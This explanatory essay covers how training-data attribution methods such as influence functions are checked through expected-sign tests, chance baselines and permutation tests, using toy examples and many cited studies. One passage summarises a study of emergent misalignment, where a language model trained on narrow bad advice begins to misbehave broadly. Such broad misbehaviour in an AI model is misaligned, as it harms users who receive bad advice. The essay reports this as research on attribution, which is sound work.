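# What sign agreement can and cannot show about attribution methods

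## What do attribution methods estimate, and why is the true influence usually unknown?

Training data attribution is the study of how much each example in a machine learning model's training set contributed to a specific model behavior, called the query. The query might be a prediction on a test image or the probability that a language model gives to a sentence. An attribution method takes the model, the training set and the query, and returns a score for every training example. Researchers use the scores to debug models and clean up training sets, and some hope to use them to work out what musicians or writers should earn when their work is used to train a model.

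Each attribution score estimates a quantity that is exactly defined but usually impractical to measure, so researchers have to check attribution methods without knowing the true value. One of the easiest checks looks only at whether the score is positive for examples that should have helped and negative for examples that should have hurt. How useful this check is depends on what the score estimates and which part of the estimate someone plans to use.

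Feature attribution, a neighbouring field, holds the trained model fixed and scores the parts of its input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt, often by altering them and observing how the output changes. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) distinguishes feature attribution, which explains a prediction in terms of the model, from attribution to training data, which explains where the model came from.

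### The removal effect and its estimate

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers inside it, so as to make the average loss over $n$ training examples small. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$. For a language model it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text. Write $\theta^*$ for the parameters after training on everything, and $\theta^*_{-z}$ for the parameters after training again without $z$. The removal effect of $z$ on a query $q$ is then

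$$\Delta(z,q) = L(q,\theta^*_{-z}) - L(q,\theta^*).$$

Researchers also call it the leave-one-out effect. A positive value means the model does worse on the query without $z$, so $z$ was helping, and a negative value means $z$ was doing harm.

In a toy case, influence can be computed by hand. The model is a single number $\theta$, fitted with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$ to the values 1, 2 and 6, so $\theta$ is their mean, 3. The query is the value 5, on which the loss is 2. Refitting without the 6 lowers the mean to 1.5 and raises the query's loss by 4.125, so the 6 helps with this query. Refitting without the 1 raises the mean to 4 and lowers the loss by 1.5, so the 1 is harmful.

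For a real model every such subtraction costs a full retraining. The influence function, a shortcut that Koh and Liang took from robust statistics, avoids the retraining. Instead of deleting $z$, give its loss a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and ask how the best parameters move. At the minimum the gradient of the training objective is zero, and it has to stay zero as $\epsilon$ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

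$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Deleting $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying by that and applying the chain rule to the query's loss yields

$$\Delta(z,q) \approx \frac1n\,\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula in this form from the removal effect. It then drops the $1/n$, which doesn't change the sign or order of the scores.

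The training gradient, on the right, is the direction in parameter space in which the loss on $z$ increases fastest. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing $z$ upsets this balance, and the parameters move in a direction that increases the loss on $z$. How far they move depends on the inverse curvature, $H^{-1}$. They move further in directions where the training loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves sharply. The query gradient, on the left, converts this movement into a change in the query's loss. The score is positive if the movement increases the query's loss too.

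In the toy case, the curvature is 1. At $\theta = 3$, the gradient is −2 for the query and −3 for the value 6, so the estimate for the 6 is $(-2)(-3)/3 = 2$.

| Value removed | Influence function | Actual removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +2.00 | +4.13 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −0.88 |
| 1 | −1.33 | −1.50 |

All three signs are right, and so is the order, yet the largest effect comes out at less than half its real size.

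The curvature term can determine the sign. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for one test image of a 7. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 was scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so no two images have a negative inner product. In fact, many of the harmful images were 7s that were, for the model, very different from the test image.

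$H$ has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, and nobody can invert it for a model with a hundred million parameters, so practical methods approximate it. The crudest approximation is the identity matrix, which ignores curvature and compares gradients directly. K-FAC is more faithful and builds each layer's share of the curvature from two much smaller matrices. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption.

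### Which way is positive?

Papers use different sign conventions. From here on, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the query's loss, so helpful examples have positive scores.

Removing an example and giving it more weight are opposite changes, so their effects have opposite signs. Koh and Liang defined their score, whose formula begins with a minus sign, as the effect of upweighting an example on the query's loss. Upweighting a helpful example lowers the loss, so its score is negative. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as a measurement with the example minus the same measurement without it. If the measurement is a loss, helpful examples also have negative influence.

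Measuring log-probability instead of loss reverses the sign again, because the loss is minus the log-probability. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measures the log-odds of the correct answer, which rise as the loss falls. Its formula has the same minus sign as Koh and Liang's, but helpful examples get positive scores because the switch to log-odds cancels the minus sign.

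| Sign for a helpful example | Removing it | Upweighting it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the query's loss | + | − |
| Effect on its log-probability or log-odds | − | + |

A verbal description of an influence score can leave its sign convention unclear. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula without a minus sign and describes it as the change in the model's prediction when the training example gets more weight. That description is correct if "prediction" means the probability, but not if it means the loss. An appendix clarifies that a positive score predicts a higher query loss after the example is removed. Anyone running a sign test has to establish the convention first, because reversing it would make a perfect method get every sign wrong.

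### Why ground truth is scarce

Measuring the effect of removing each example from a training set of a million would take a million retrainings, and even a small sample takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues checked their method against real removals on GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They cut the training set to 1,024 sequences and removed 50 of them, one at a time. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, keeping the starting parameters and the order of the data the same within each seed. This took 2,550 training runs, and covering all 1,024 sequences would have taken 51,250. The same paper reports attribution scores for a model with 70 billion parameters over 3.8 million training examples, where such a check is infeasible.

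The 50 seeds were needed because training is partly random. Starting parameters and data order vary, so two runs on identical data give two different models, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress how hard this makes it to separate the effect of the data from chance. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on many random subsets of a dataset, with several seeds per subset, and compared the variance due to the seeds with the variance due to the choice of subset. For the median query, the ratio of seed variance to subset variance was 0.19 for BERT, a language model, on a task of matching questions to answers, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 3.43 for a small image classifier. In the image case, the seed affected the output more than the choice of subset did. Averaging over five seeds, a common practice,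 reduces 3.43 to about 0.69, which is still a lot of noise. These figures are for whole subsets. Removing a single example changes a model far less, so its effect is presumably even harder to detect.

Even unlimited retraining might not settle an example's true influence. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) imagine two suspect examples. Removing one raises accuracy by 0.1% every time, while removing the other raises it by 1%, but only in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, so which example matters more depends on whether the developer trains once or trains many times and keeps the best model. In a related case, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that dropping one data point from a small regression problem shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A removal effect averaged over seeds would miss most of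 that added variation. The true influence also depends on what is being measured, as *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows, because a different choice of behaviour, data change or training process defines a different influence.

Outsiders often cannot retrain at all. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish investigators who have the training algorithm, those who have checkpoints saved along the way, and those who have only the finished model. Most people who download an open-weight model are in the last position; Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, give Llama and Qwen as examples of models available only as a final checkpoint. From a finished model, Wei and colleagues argue, there is no going back in time to find out what an example contributed. They propose measuring the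 model's sensitivity instead: continue training from the final parameters, once with the example and once without, and average the difference over many random orderings. This is a reasonable question to ask, but it is a different question, and it still requires the training data. Developers of music generators, for one, rarely disclose where theirs came from, according to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*

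### Direction, order and size

Not every use of attribution needs scores that are right in every respect. Scores can be right in direction, meaning that each has the same sign as the removal effect; in order, meaning that a higher score always goes with a higher removal effect; and in size, meaning that the scores match the effects in magnitude, so a plot of measured against predicted effects follows a line with slope 1 through the origin.

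If a method gets the sizes of the influences right, it also gets their signs and order right, but correct signs or order don't guarantee correct sizes, or each other. Adding 10 to every score preserves the order but may change some signs. Swapping the magnitudes of two positive scores preserves the signs but changes the order, and multiplying every score by a thousand makes only the sizes wrong. Some common practices deliberately discard size. For example, Sindlinger and colleagues rescale all gradients to unit length so that a few outliers do not dominate. Dividing by a length cannot change a sign, but it can change which example ranks first, and the resulting score is a cosine between −1 and 1 rather than a change in loss.

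Finding harmful data depends mainly on knowing whether an example raises or lowers the loss. Panda and colleagues ask whether deleting a suspect example would lower the loss by more than chance would explain. In practice, someone with a large dataset wants to see the most harmful examples first, so their ranking also matters somewhat.

Choosing the top examples depends on the order of the scores, mainly near the top, so scores that were all a thousand times too large would select the same examples. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text about biosecurity and scored every token of that text for its effect on a biosecurity test. When they removed the top-scoring 10% of tokens and retrained, the test loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

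Paying contributors requires an estimate of how large each one's influence is. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues analyse, a royalty is a rate times the attribution score times revenue, so a score that is twice too large doubles the correct payment. They tested attribution methods on music generators, taking as ground truth the effect of leaving out a creator's entire catalogue, and found that two methods can rank creators similarly while their scores differ by orders of magnitude. On an audio model trained on 22 catalogues, the slope of true contribution on measured contribution was negative for 6 creators under EK-FAC (a refinement of K-FAC) and for 3 under D-TRAK. For those creators, a higher score went with a lower true contribution, so royalties would have risen as contributions fell. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a method that gains its speed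 by learning only the ranking of training images. The paper mentions compensation as a possible application but notes that the degree of influence may be lost. That seems a serious obstacle, since a ranking doesn't determine how to divide the money.

### What researchers use instead

Because the true influence is usually unknown, researchers plant poisoned or mislabelled examples and check whether a method finds them. They also test whether it retrieves known sources. Quirke and colleagues supply synthetic facts for models too large to retrain, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses controlled corpora in which one property changes at a time. The *DATE-LM* (2025) benchmark tests methods on tasks such as selecting training data or filtering out toxic text. When retraining is feasible, researchers retrain small models on random subsets of the data and often report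 the linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) argues that substituting indirect tasks for the true influence does not address attribution itself. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* raises the opposite concern, that retraining targets are so noisy that a method could agree with them and still be no better at retrieval.

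The remaining substitute for measuring the removal effect is the expected sign. Researchers use theory or the design of an experiment to predict whether a particular training example should help or harm a particular query, then compare the sign of the score with that prediction.

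## How is an expected-sign test built, and where do the expected signs come from?

An expected-sign test takes five steps:

1. Choose pairs, each made up of a training example and a query.
2. For each pair, work out whether the example should help or harm the query, and record the answer before computing any scores.
3. Compute the scores.
4. Count the pairs in which the score has the expected sign. Their share is the sign agreement.
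5. Compare that share with the chance baseline, which is what a score with no relevant information would reach on the same pairs.

The toy model that fits a mean to the values 1, 2 and 6 is simple enough to illustrate all five steps. Removing a value moves the mean away from that value, so the loss rises if the query is on the same side of the mean as the removed value. If the query is on the other side, the loss falls, unless the mean overshoots and ends up farther from the query than it started. The mean is 3 and the query is 5, so the expected signs are plus for the 6 and minus for the 1 and the 2. The influence function gave +2.00, −1.33 and −0.67, so the sign agreement is three out of three. The last step is needed because a score that was negative for every value would still have got two out of three.

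Recording the expected signs before seeing the scores matters because a score is easy to explain afterward. Almost any training sentence has something in common with a given query and also differs from it in some way that could make it harmful.

The test has no standard form. Some researchers look at the signs of individual pairs, some compare the average scores of two groups of examples, and some check only the top of the ranking. Few report the fraction of signs that match theory. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* reports sign agreement, the fraction of candidate training examples for which two measurements of influence have the same sign, calculated for each query and then averaged across queries. But both signs come from measurements or estimates, not predictions made in advance.

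The expected sign must also describe the same quantity as the score. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to study how training sentences shape a language model's grammatical preferences. It interprets a score as how those preferences respond when a sentence gets more weight, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it. An expected sign derived for retraining could therefore be correct for retraining but the wrong standard for such a score.

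### Where the expectation comes from

Expected signs can come from algebra, from a property planted in the data, from the labels of the two examples, or from intuition about their content. These sources are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, because each relies more on assumption than the one before.

Algebra provides the strongest support for an expected sign when the model is simple enough to solve for the influence itself. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a two-layer linear network that learns which features belong to objects such as a dog, a sparrow or a pine, and learns broad distinctions before fine ones. They derived how the influence of one object on another changes during training. While the network is learning to tell animals from plants, training on the dog helps it with the sparrow and hurts it on the pine, but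 later hurts it on the sparrow too. They then retrained the network without individual objects, and the measured changes in loss followed a similar pattern. Few expected signs have this much support, and nobody can do the same derivation for a large language model.

For larger classifiers, the algebra usually covers only the last layer. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, worked out the product of two examples' loss gradients there. Let $u$ be the features that the last layer receives for an example, $p$ the probabilities that the model gives to the classes, and $y$ the correct answer, written as a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Then

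$$\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z') = \big[(p-y)\cdot(p'-y')\big]\,(u\cdot u').$$

The factor in square brackets compares the model's errors on the two examples, and the other factor compares their features. If the examples have the same label, the error factor is always positive, so the sign depends only on the features. If the labels differ, the error factor is always negative with two classes, but with three or more it can be positive, for instance when the model assigns substantial probability to the same third class for both examples. When the labels differ and the model is confident about both examples, the error factor is close to zero.

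So the familiar rule that same-class examples help and examples from another class harm holds for this product if there are two classes and the features of all examples point in broadly the same direction. *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) derives the same rule for a two-class classifier. It argues that features tend to point in similar directions, whatever the class, in networks with activation functions such as GeLU, whose outputs are never far below zero.

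However, the product of two gradients is itself an attribution score, obtained by replacing the curvature with the identity matrix. Testing a gradient-product method against this algebra therefore checks little more than the code. The algebra is a much weaker prediction of the removal effect because it leaves out the curvature. In Koh and Liang's experiment with handwritten digits, the scores always followed the rule when the curvature was left out, but often broke it when the curvature was included.

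Expected signs can also come from an experiment instead of algebra. Researchers plant a property in a known part of the training data, or find a part that already has it, and train a second model without that part. If the second model lacks the resulting behaviour, the omitted data must have taught it, so those examples should have positive scores. The retraining confirms this only for the group as a whole. If ten thousand sentences together teach a grammatical construction, some of them may contribute nothing or even do harm, so the expected sign is more secure for the group's average than for any one sentence.

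Labels are an easier source of expected signs, since most classification datasets already have them. Nguyen and colleagues checked the rule about classes on positive and negative film reviews. For two correctly labelled reviews of the same class, the gradient product was almost always positive. For reviews of different classes, the products clustered tightly around zero and were equally likely to be positive or negative. With two classes, the error factor for such a pair is always negative, so if the last-layer algebra applies, the even split must come from the features, whose dot products were evidently not all positive in this model. A sign test that includes many pairs from different classes would mostly measure noise.

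*AIDE* (2024), which describes a method for explaining predictions with training examples, makes the more general objection that a training example's influence does not indicate its class. An example with the same label as the query and one with a different label can both support a prediction, from opposite sides of the decision boundary.

Wrong labels give a clearer expectation. Nguyen and colleagues found that a mislabelled example tends to have a strongly negative influence on correctly labelled examples of its true class, and a small, erratic influence on other classes. Averaging over all the classes dilutes the signal. In a task of labelling names in news text, many mislabelled words had positive average scores. Nguyen and colleagues therefore computed one score per class and kept the lowest, which was almost always negative for mislabelled words. The sign of the lowest score means very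 little, though, because correctly labelled words can easily have a negative lowest score too. The task had five classes, and a correctly labelled word has one clearly positive score and four that could be positive or negative. If the signs of those four were independent coin flips, the lowest score would be negative about 94% of the time. The lowest score is still useful for ranking words suspected of being mislabelled, which is how Nguyen and colleagues used it.

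*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) uses deliberate label errors. For one misclassified handwritten digit, all ten of the most harmful training images had flipped labels. For one misclassified chest X-ray, only three of the ten did. The paper describes this as significant because only 20% of the training labels had been flipped. But ten images picked at random would include three or more with flipped labels about a third of the time, so the X-ray result is very weak evidence.

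Some label checks don't use signs. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) proposes merging the ten classes of an image dataset into animals and vehicles, training a model on the merged classes, and checking whether the top-ranked training image for a cat is another cat. A frog would fail this check, although it is also an animal. A simpler version, without merged classes, checks whether the top-ranked training image has the same class as the query. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) gives its baseline as $1/C$ for random scores with $C$ equally common classes. Because these checks use only one training example per query, a method could pass them with most of its signs wrong.

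Intuition about content, such as the guess that text resembling the query should help, is the weakest source of expected signs. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) used documents' similarity to a query to predict which ones were influential, and reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. This means that a randomly chosen influential document is more similar to the query than a randomly chosen non-influential one 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The agreement grew with better influence estimators, so part of the disagreement may come from errors in the influence scores.

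More specific intuitions don't seem to do much better. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice in a narrow area starts to misbehave more widely. A language model rated the training examples on five properties: how wrong the advice was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user was, how subtle the problem was and how confident the answer sounded. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated only moderately with the influence scores. Choosing training data by the ratings changed the rate of misalignment less than choosing it by influence scores from EK-FAC. A sign test that used the ratings as its standard would have penalized the influence scores for disagreeing with a worse predictor.

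### A planted property in language models

Sindlinger and colleagues ran an unusually careful test with a known property, on GPT-2-type language models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (word fragments). They looked at four points of English grammar and facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For the grammar, they used a parser to find the sentences containing each construction and removed them from the corpus. For each fact, they removed sentences that mention both entities, and sentences that mention only one of them if that entity was rare enough.

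They then trained one model on the full corpus and another, with the same starting parameters, on the filtered corpus. Each grammar query was a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They kept a query only if the full model gave the correct sentence the higher probability and the filtered model did not. Without the second model, a low score for the filtered-out sentences would be ambiguous, because the full model might have learned the construction from other text.

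Filtering worked for most of the four grammatical constructions. For negative polarity items, words like "anymore" that normally need a negation, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 54% at 5.6 billion tokens, where guessing gives 50%. Facts were much harder to isolate, and filtering lowered accuracy on them by less than four percentage points. Only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in another, Wikipedia, met the condition that the full model had learned them and the filtered model had not.

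The score for a training sentence $z$ is a contrast between its influence on the correct sentence, $s^+$, and its influence on the incorrect one, $s^-$:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z,s^+) - I(z,s^-).$$

A sentence that only taught the model about boys and injuries should help both members of the pair about equally, so the subtraction cancels its effect. If the contrast is positive, removing $z$ should weaken the model's preference for the correct sentence.

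This reading is only approximate, because Sindlinger and colleagues scale gradients to unit length, which can change the sign of a difference between two scores. Suppose the unscaled influences on two queries are 6 and 5, so the difference is +1. If the queries' gradients have lengths 3 and 2, the scaled influences are 2 and 2.5, and the difference becomes −0.5.

In theory, the contrast should be clearly positive for sentences with the property and not positive for the rest of the corpus. For the rest, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the average contrast was lower than for sentences with the property, instead of comparing it with zero. They explain that any fixed threshold would itself need a justification.

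Avoiding zero makes sense because text outside the filtered set can give real, indirect help. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it links "boy" to a masculine word. Sentences like this could raise the average for the rest of the corpus above zero even if the method made no mistake.

But comparing averages also makes the test easier to pass. A method would pass with an average contrast of 0.5 for sentences with the property and 0.4 for everything else, even though the theory predicts zero for the second number. An average can also be positive when most of the signs are wrong. For example, nine contrasts of −0.1 and one of +2 average +0.11. So a pass shows that scores differ in the expected direction on average, but not how many individual signs are right.

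Sindlinger and colleagues tested three ways of handling the curvature: GradSim, which uses the identity matrix; TrackStar, which estimates the curvature from compressed gradients of the training data and the queries; and K-FAC. The methods passed the test for the large majority of combinations of property, method and amount of training data. The exceptions were GradSim on negative polarity items, and both GradSim and K-FAC on reflexives, although K-FAC was the most consistent overall.

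They also ranked the training sentences by contrast for each query and counted how many of the top 10 had the property. The results were much more mixed. For the models trained on the most data, the table compares the best result among the three methods with that of BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query.

| Property | Example | Best share of top 10 | BM25 compared with the best method |
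|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Worse |
| Wh-islands | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | About equal |
| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | Better, at 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Worse |
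| Facts, Wikipedia | same kind | 26% | Worse |

A method can pass the comparison of averages and still do badly in the top 10. Suppose that 1% of five million sentences have the property, and that contrasts are normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0.5 for sentences with the property and 0 for the rest. The difference in averages would be unmistakable, and 69% of the sentences with the property would have a positive contrast. Yet only about one of the top 10 sentences would have the property, because the other 99% of the corpus is so large that it would contain most of the highest contrasts by chance.

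BM25's perfect result for reflexives also needs careful interpretation. The two sentences in each pair differ only in a word like "himself" or "herself", so a search for that word finds the filtered-out sentences directly. This shows that the filtered-out set was easy to recognize by its vocabulary, but not that BM25 can identify what the model learned from, and the test can't fully separate the two. Still, a keyword search would have been much better than an influence function for finding those sentences.

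Many of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the property were relevant in some other way. For grammar, most contained part of the construction or something related to it. For facts, with K-FAC and Wikipedia, only 19% of the top 10 mentioned both entities and 66% mentioned just one. The 22% that were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", look more like an artefact. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute them to the unit-length scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. They trained with only one random seed, so it is unclear how much the percentages would change if the training were repeated.

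### Sign agreement in feature attribution

In feature attribution, "sign agreement" is a specific metric, not simply the share of matching signs. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduced it after interviews with 25 data scientists about when they think two explanations of the same prediction conflict. Nineteen mentioned explanations that disagree about which direction a feature pushes the prediction. All but one thought that score sizes from different methods were not directly comparable, so the metric ignores them.

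Sign agreement compares the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in each of two explanations. It is the number of features that are in both top-$k$ lists with the same sign, divided by $k$. A feature in only one list counts as a failure, even if both methods gave it the same sign. Krishna and colleagues used the metric to compare methods with one another, so a high value could also mean that two methods make the same mistakes.

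In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) turned it into a test of accuracy by applying it to logistic regression, where each feature has a known coefficient, and using the coefficients as the true explanation. The table shows some of their results on HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features. LIME and SHAP are widely used methods that alter the input and measure how the output changes. The last column is the second number divided by the first, which gives how often the sign was right among the shared features.

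| Method | Top features shared with the truth | Sign agreement | Signs right among shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.076 | 51% |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.195 | 100% |
| Gradient × Input | 0.205 | 0.205 | 100% |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.910 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |

Gradient × Input has a sign agreement of only 0.205 because most of its top features are not among the true top features. Those that match all have the correct sign. On Adult Income, a census dataset, its sign agreement again equals the fraction of top features that match, at 0.359.

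The choice of ground truth explains much of this. For logistic regression, the plain gradient is the list of coefficients multiplied by a single positive number, so its perfect score is guaranteed. Gradient × Input also multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value. If one feature has coefficient 2 and value 0.1, and another has coefficient 1 and value 0.9, the first has the larger coefficient but the second contributes more to the output. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that gradients are therefore an unsuitable ground truth for methods that try to divide the output among the features. By their standard, an ideal method for a linear model gives scores proportional to coefficient times value, which is what Gradient × Input computes.

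Values of this metric can't be compared with a plain share of matching signs. Random scores get about half the signs right on a plain count but reach only 0.076 on this metric for HELOC, because they rarely pick out the right features. A method with no wrong signs among the features that counted got 0.205 on HELOC, which would be far worse than guessing if it were a plain share.

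## What agreement would chance produce?

A random score gets half the signs right on a plain count only if positives and negatives are equally common, either among the expected signs or among the scores. Let $p$ be the share of pairs with a positive expected sign and $q$ the share with a positive score. If the scores have nothing to do with the expected signs, both are positive in a fraction $pq$ of the pairs and both are negative in a fraction $(1-p)(1-q)$. The chance baseline is the sum:

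$$A_0 = pq+(1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

In the second form, the last term vanishes when either share is one half. Otherwise the baseline can be far from 50%.

| Positive expected signs | Positive scores | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% |

Researchers mostly look for helpful examples, so most of the signs they expect are positive. Gradient products also lean positive when all the gradients share a common direction. If 80% of the expected signs and 80% of a method's signs are positive, the method would match 68% of the signs by chance. A score that is always positive would match 80%.

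Signs can also be balanced overall but skewed within each query. Suppose that 90% of the expected signs are positive for half of the queries and 10% for the other half. A score that assigns signs at random, but in the right proportion for each kind of query, gets 82% right. The formula applied to all the pairs together gives only 50%, because positives and negatives are equally common overall. It is safer to apply the formula to each query separately and average the results.

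### An unbalanced case

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested the same mathematical kind of prediction that influence functions make, but for changes to a language model's internal activity instead of its training data. They edited the model's internal state while it processed a fixed piece of reasoning and measured whether the edit raised or lowered the log-probability of a particular answer. They predicted the direction of the change from a gradient. Across 82 questions, the measured effect was positive for 27 and negative for 55, and the prediction had the right sign for 73 (89%).

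Always guessing negative would have been right for 55 of the 82 questions, or 67%, so 67% is a fairer comparison than 50%. The imbalance comes entirely from the health questions, where 45 of the 62 effects were negative. Always guessing negative would have been right for 73% of those, and the prediction was right for 87%. The 20 mathematics questions had ten effects of each sign, so the same guess would have been right for 50%, and the prediction was right for 95%.

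Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of guessing the more common sign. It averages the share of positive pairs the method gets right and the share of negative pairs it gets right. A score that is positive at random in a fraction $q$ of cases gets $q$ of the positives right and $1-q$ of the negatives, which averages to one half for any $q$, including $q=0$, where every guess is negative. Hu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 89.93%, which works out to 25 of the 27 positives and 48 of the 55 negatives, so the imbalance between the signs explains almost none of their prediction's success.

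Balanced accuracy gives more weight to each pair with the rarer sign. Here, one positive effect moves it by 1.9 percentage points and one negative effect by 0.9, so a few unusual positives could change the result. Balanced accuracy over all pairs also doesn't correct for skew within queries, since the score that depends only on the kind of query would still get 82%.

### The sign test and dependent pairs

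Suppose a method gets 60 of 100 signs right and the baseline really is 50%. The binomial sign test treats every pair as a fair coin flip and computes the probability of 60 or more heads:

$$\Pr(X\ge 60)=2^{-100}\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\approx 0.028.$$

This probability is below the usual 5% threshold. The lowest score that would pass is 59 right, with a p-value of 0.044; 58 right gives 0.067. The test is one-sided because only agreement above chance counts as evidence for the method.

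The calculation assumes that the 100 pairs are independent. They rarely are, because it is easy to generate many pairs from a few queries. All the scores for one query use the same query gradient, so the direction of that gradient can make many of the query's signs right or wrong together.

Suppose the 100 pairs come from 10 queries with 10 training examples each. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between getting one pair right and getting another pair from the same query right, and let $m$ be the number of pairs per query. The variance of the sign agreement is larger than for independent pairs by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also uses:

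$$D = 1+\rho(m-1).$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 0.3\times 9 = 3.7$, so the 100 pairs carry about as much information as $100/3.7 \approx 27$ independent ones. The standard error rises from 5 percentage points to 9.6. An agreement of 60% is now about one standard error above 50%, and the result is no longer significant, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.15.

Adding training examples for the same 10 queries barely helps. With 100 examples per query there would be 1,000 pairs, but the design effect would be 30.7, so they would be equivalent to only about 33 independent pairs. That is already about the maximum for 10 queries with this correlation, $10/0.3 \approx 33$, however many examples are added. Adding new queries would help much more.

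In practice, nobody knows $\rho$ in advance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) addresses the same problem in language model benchmarks, where several questions may share a passage, and recommends clustered standard errors. These add up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so errors in the same direction increase the standard error. If the answers within a cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, the adjustment disappears.

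Ten queries are too few for clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20, tests at a nominal 5% level produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested clustered standard errors on simulated benchmarks and also found that they can fail on small samples.

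A cruder approach is to reduce each query to a single number. Hu and colleagues had 348 recorded pieces of reasoning from 82 questions, but averaged within each question and counted the 82 resulting signs. With 10 queries and a 50% baseline, one could count the queries where the method gets more than half of the signs right. The p-value is 0.055 for eight such queries and 0.011 for nine, so the method would need at least nine to get below 0.05.

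### Permutation by query

A permutation test requires neither the baseline formula nor an estimate of $\rho$. If every query uses the same training examples, the scores form a table with one row per query and one column per training example. The test keeps the expected signs fixed, shuffles whole rows of scores among the queries, and recomputes the sign agreement. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, whose sign agreement is at least as high as the original's.

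Shuffling whole rows keeps each query's scores together, so the shuffled tables have the same skew and the same correlation within queries as the real one. Shuffling individual cells would break that correlation and make the chance results look more tightly clustered than they are, which is the same mistake as treating 100 dependent pairs as 100 independent coin flips.

The toy model from earlier, which fits a mean of 3 to the values 1, 2 and 6, shows how this works. Its original query has the value 5. Adding a second query with the value 0 puts one query on each side of the mean, so their expected signs are opposite. The influence function gets all six signs right, but it gets none right after the two rows are swapped. Two queries allow only two arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.5. Ten queries allow about 3.6 million arrangements, so the p-value can be much lower.

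Row shuffling detects only information that links particular examples to particular queries. A method that gives mislabelled examples negative scores for every query could have excellent sign agreement, but the agreement would be just as good after a shuffle, so the p-value would be high. If the expected signs are the same for every query, shuffling rows can't change the agreement. In that case, one can instead reverse all the signs in randomly chosen rows, provided a 50% baseline is justified.

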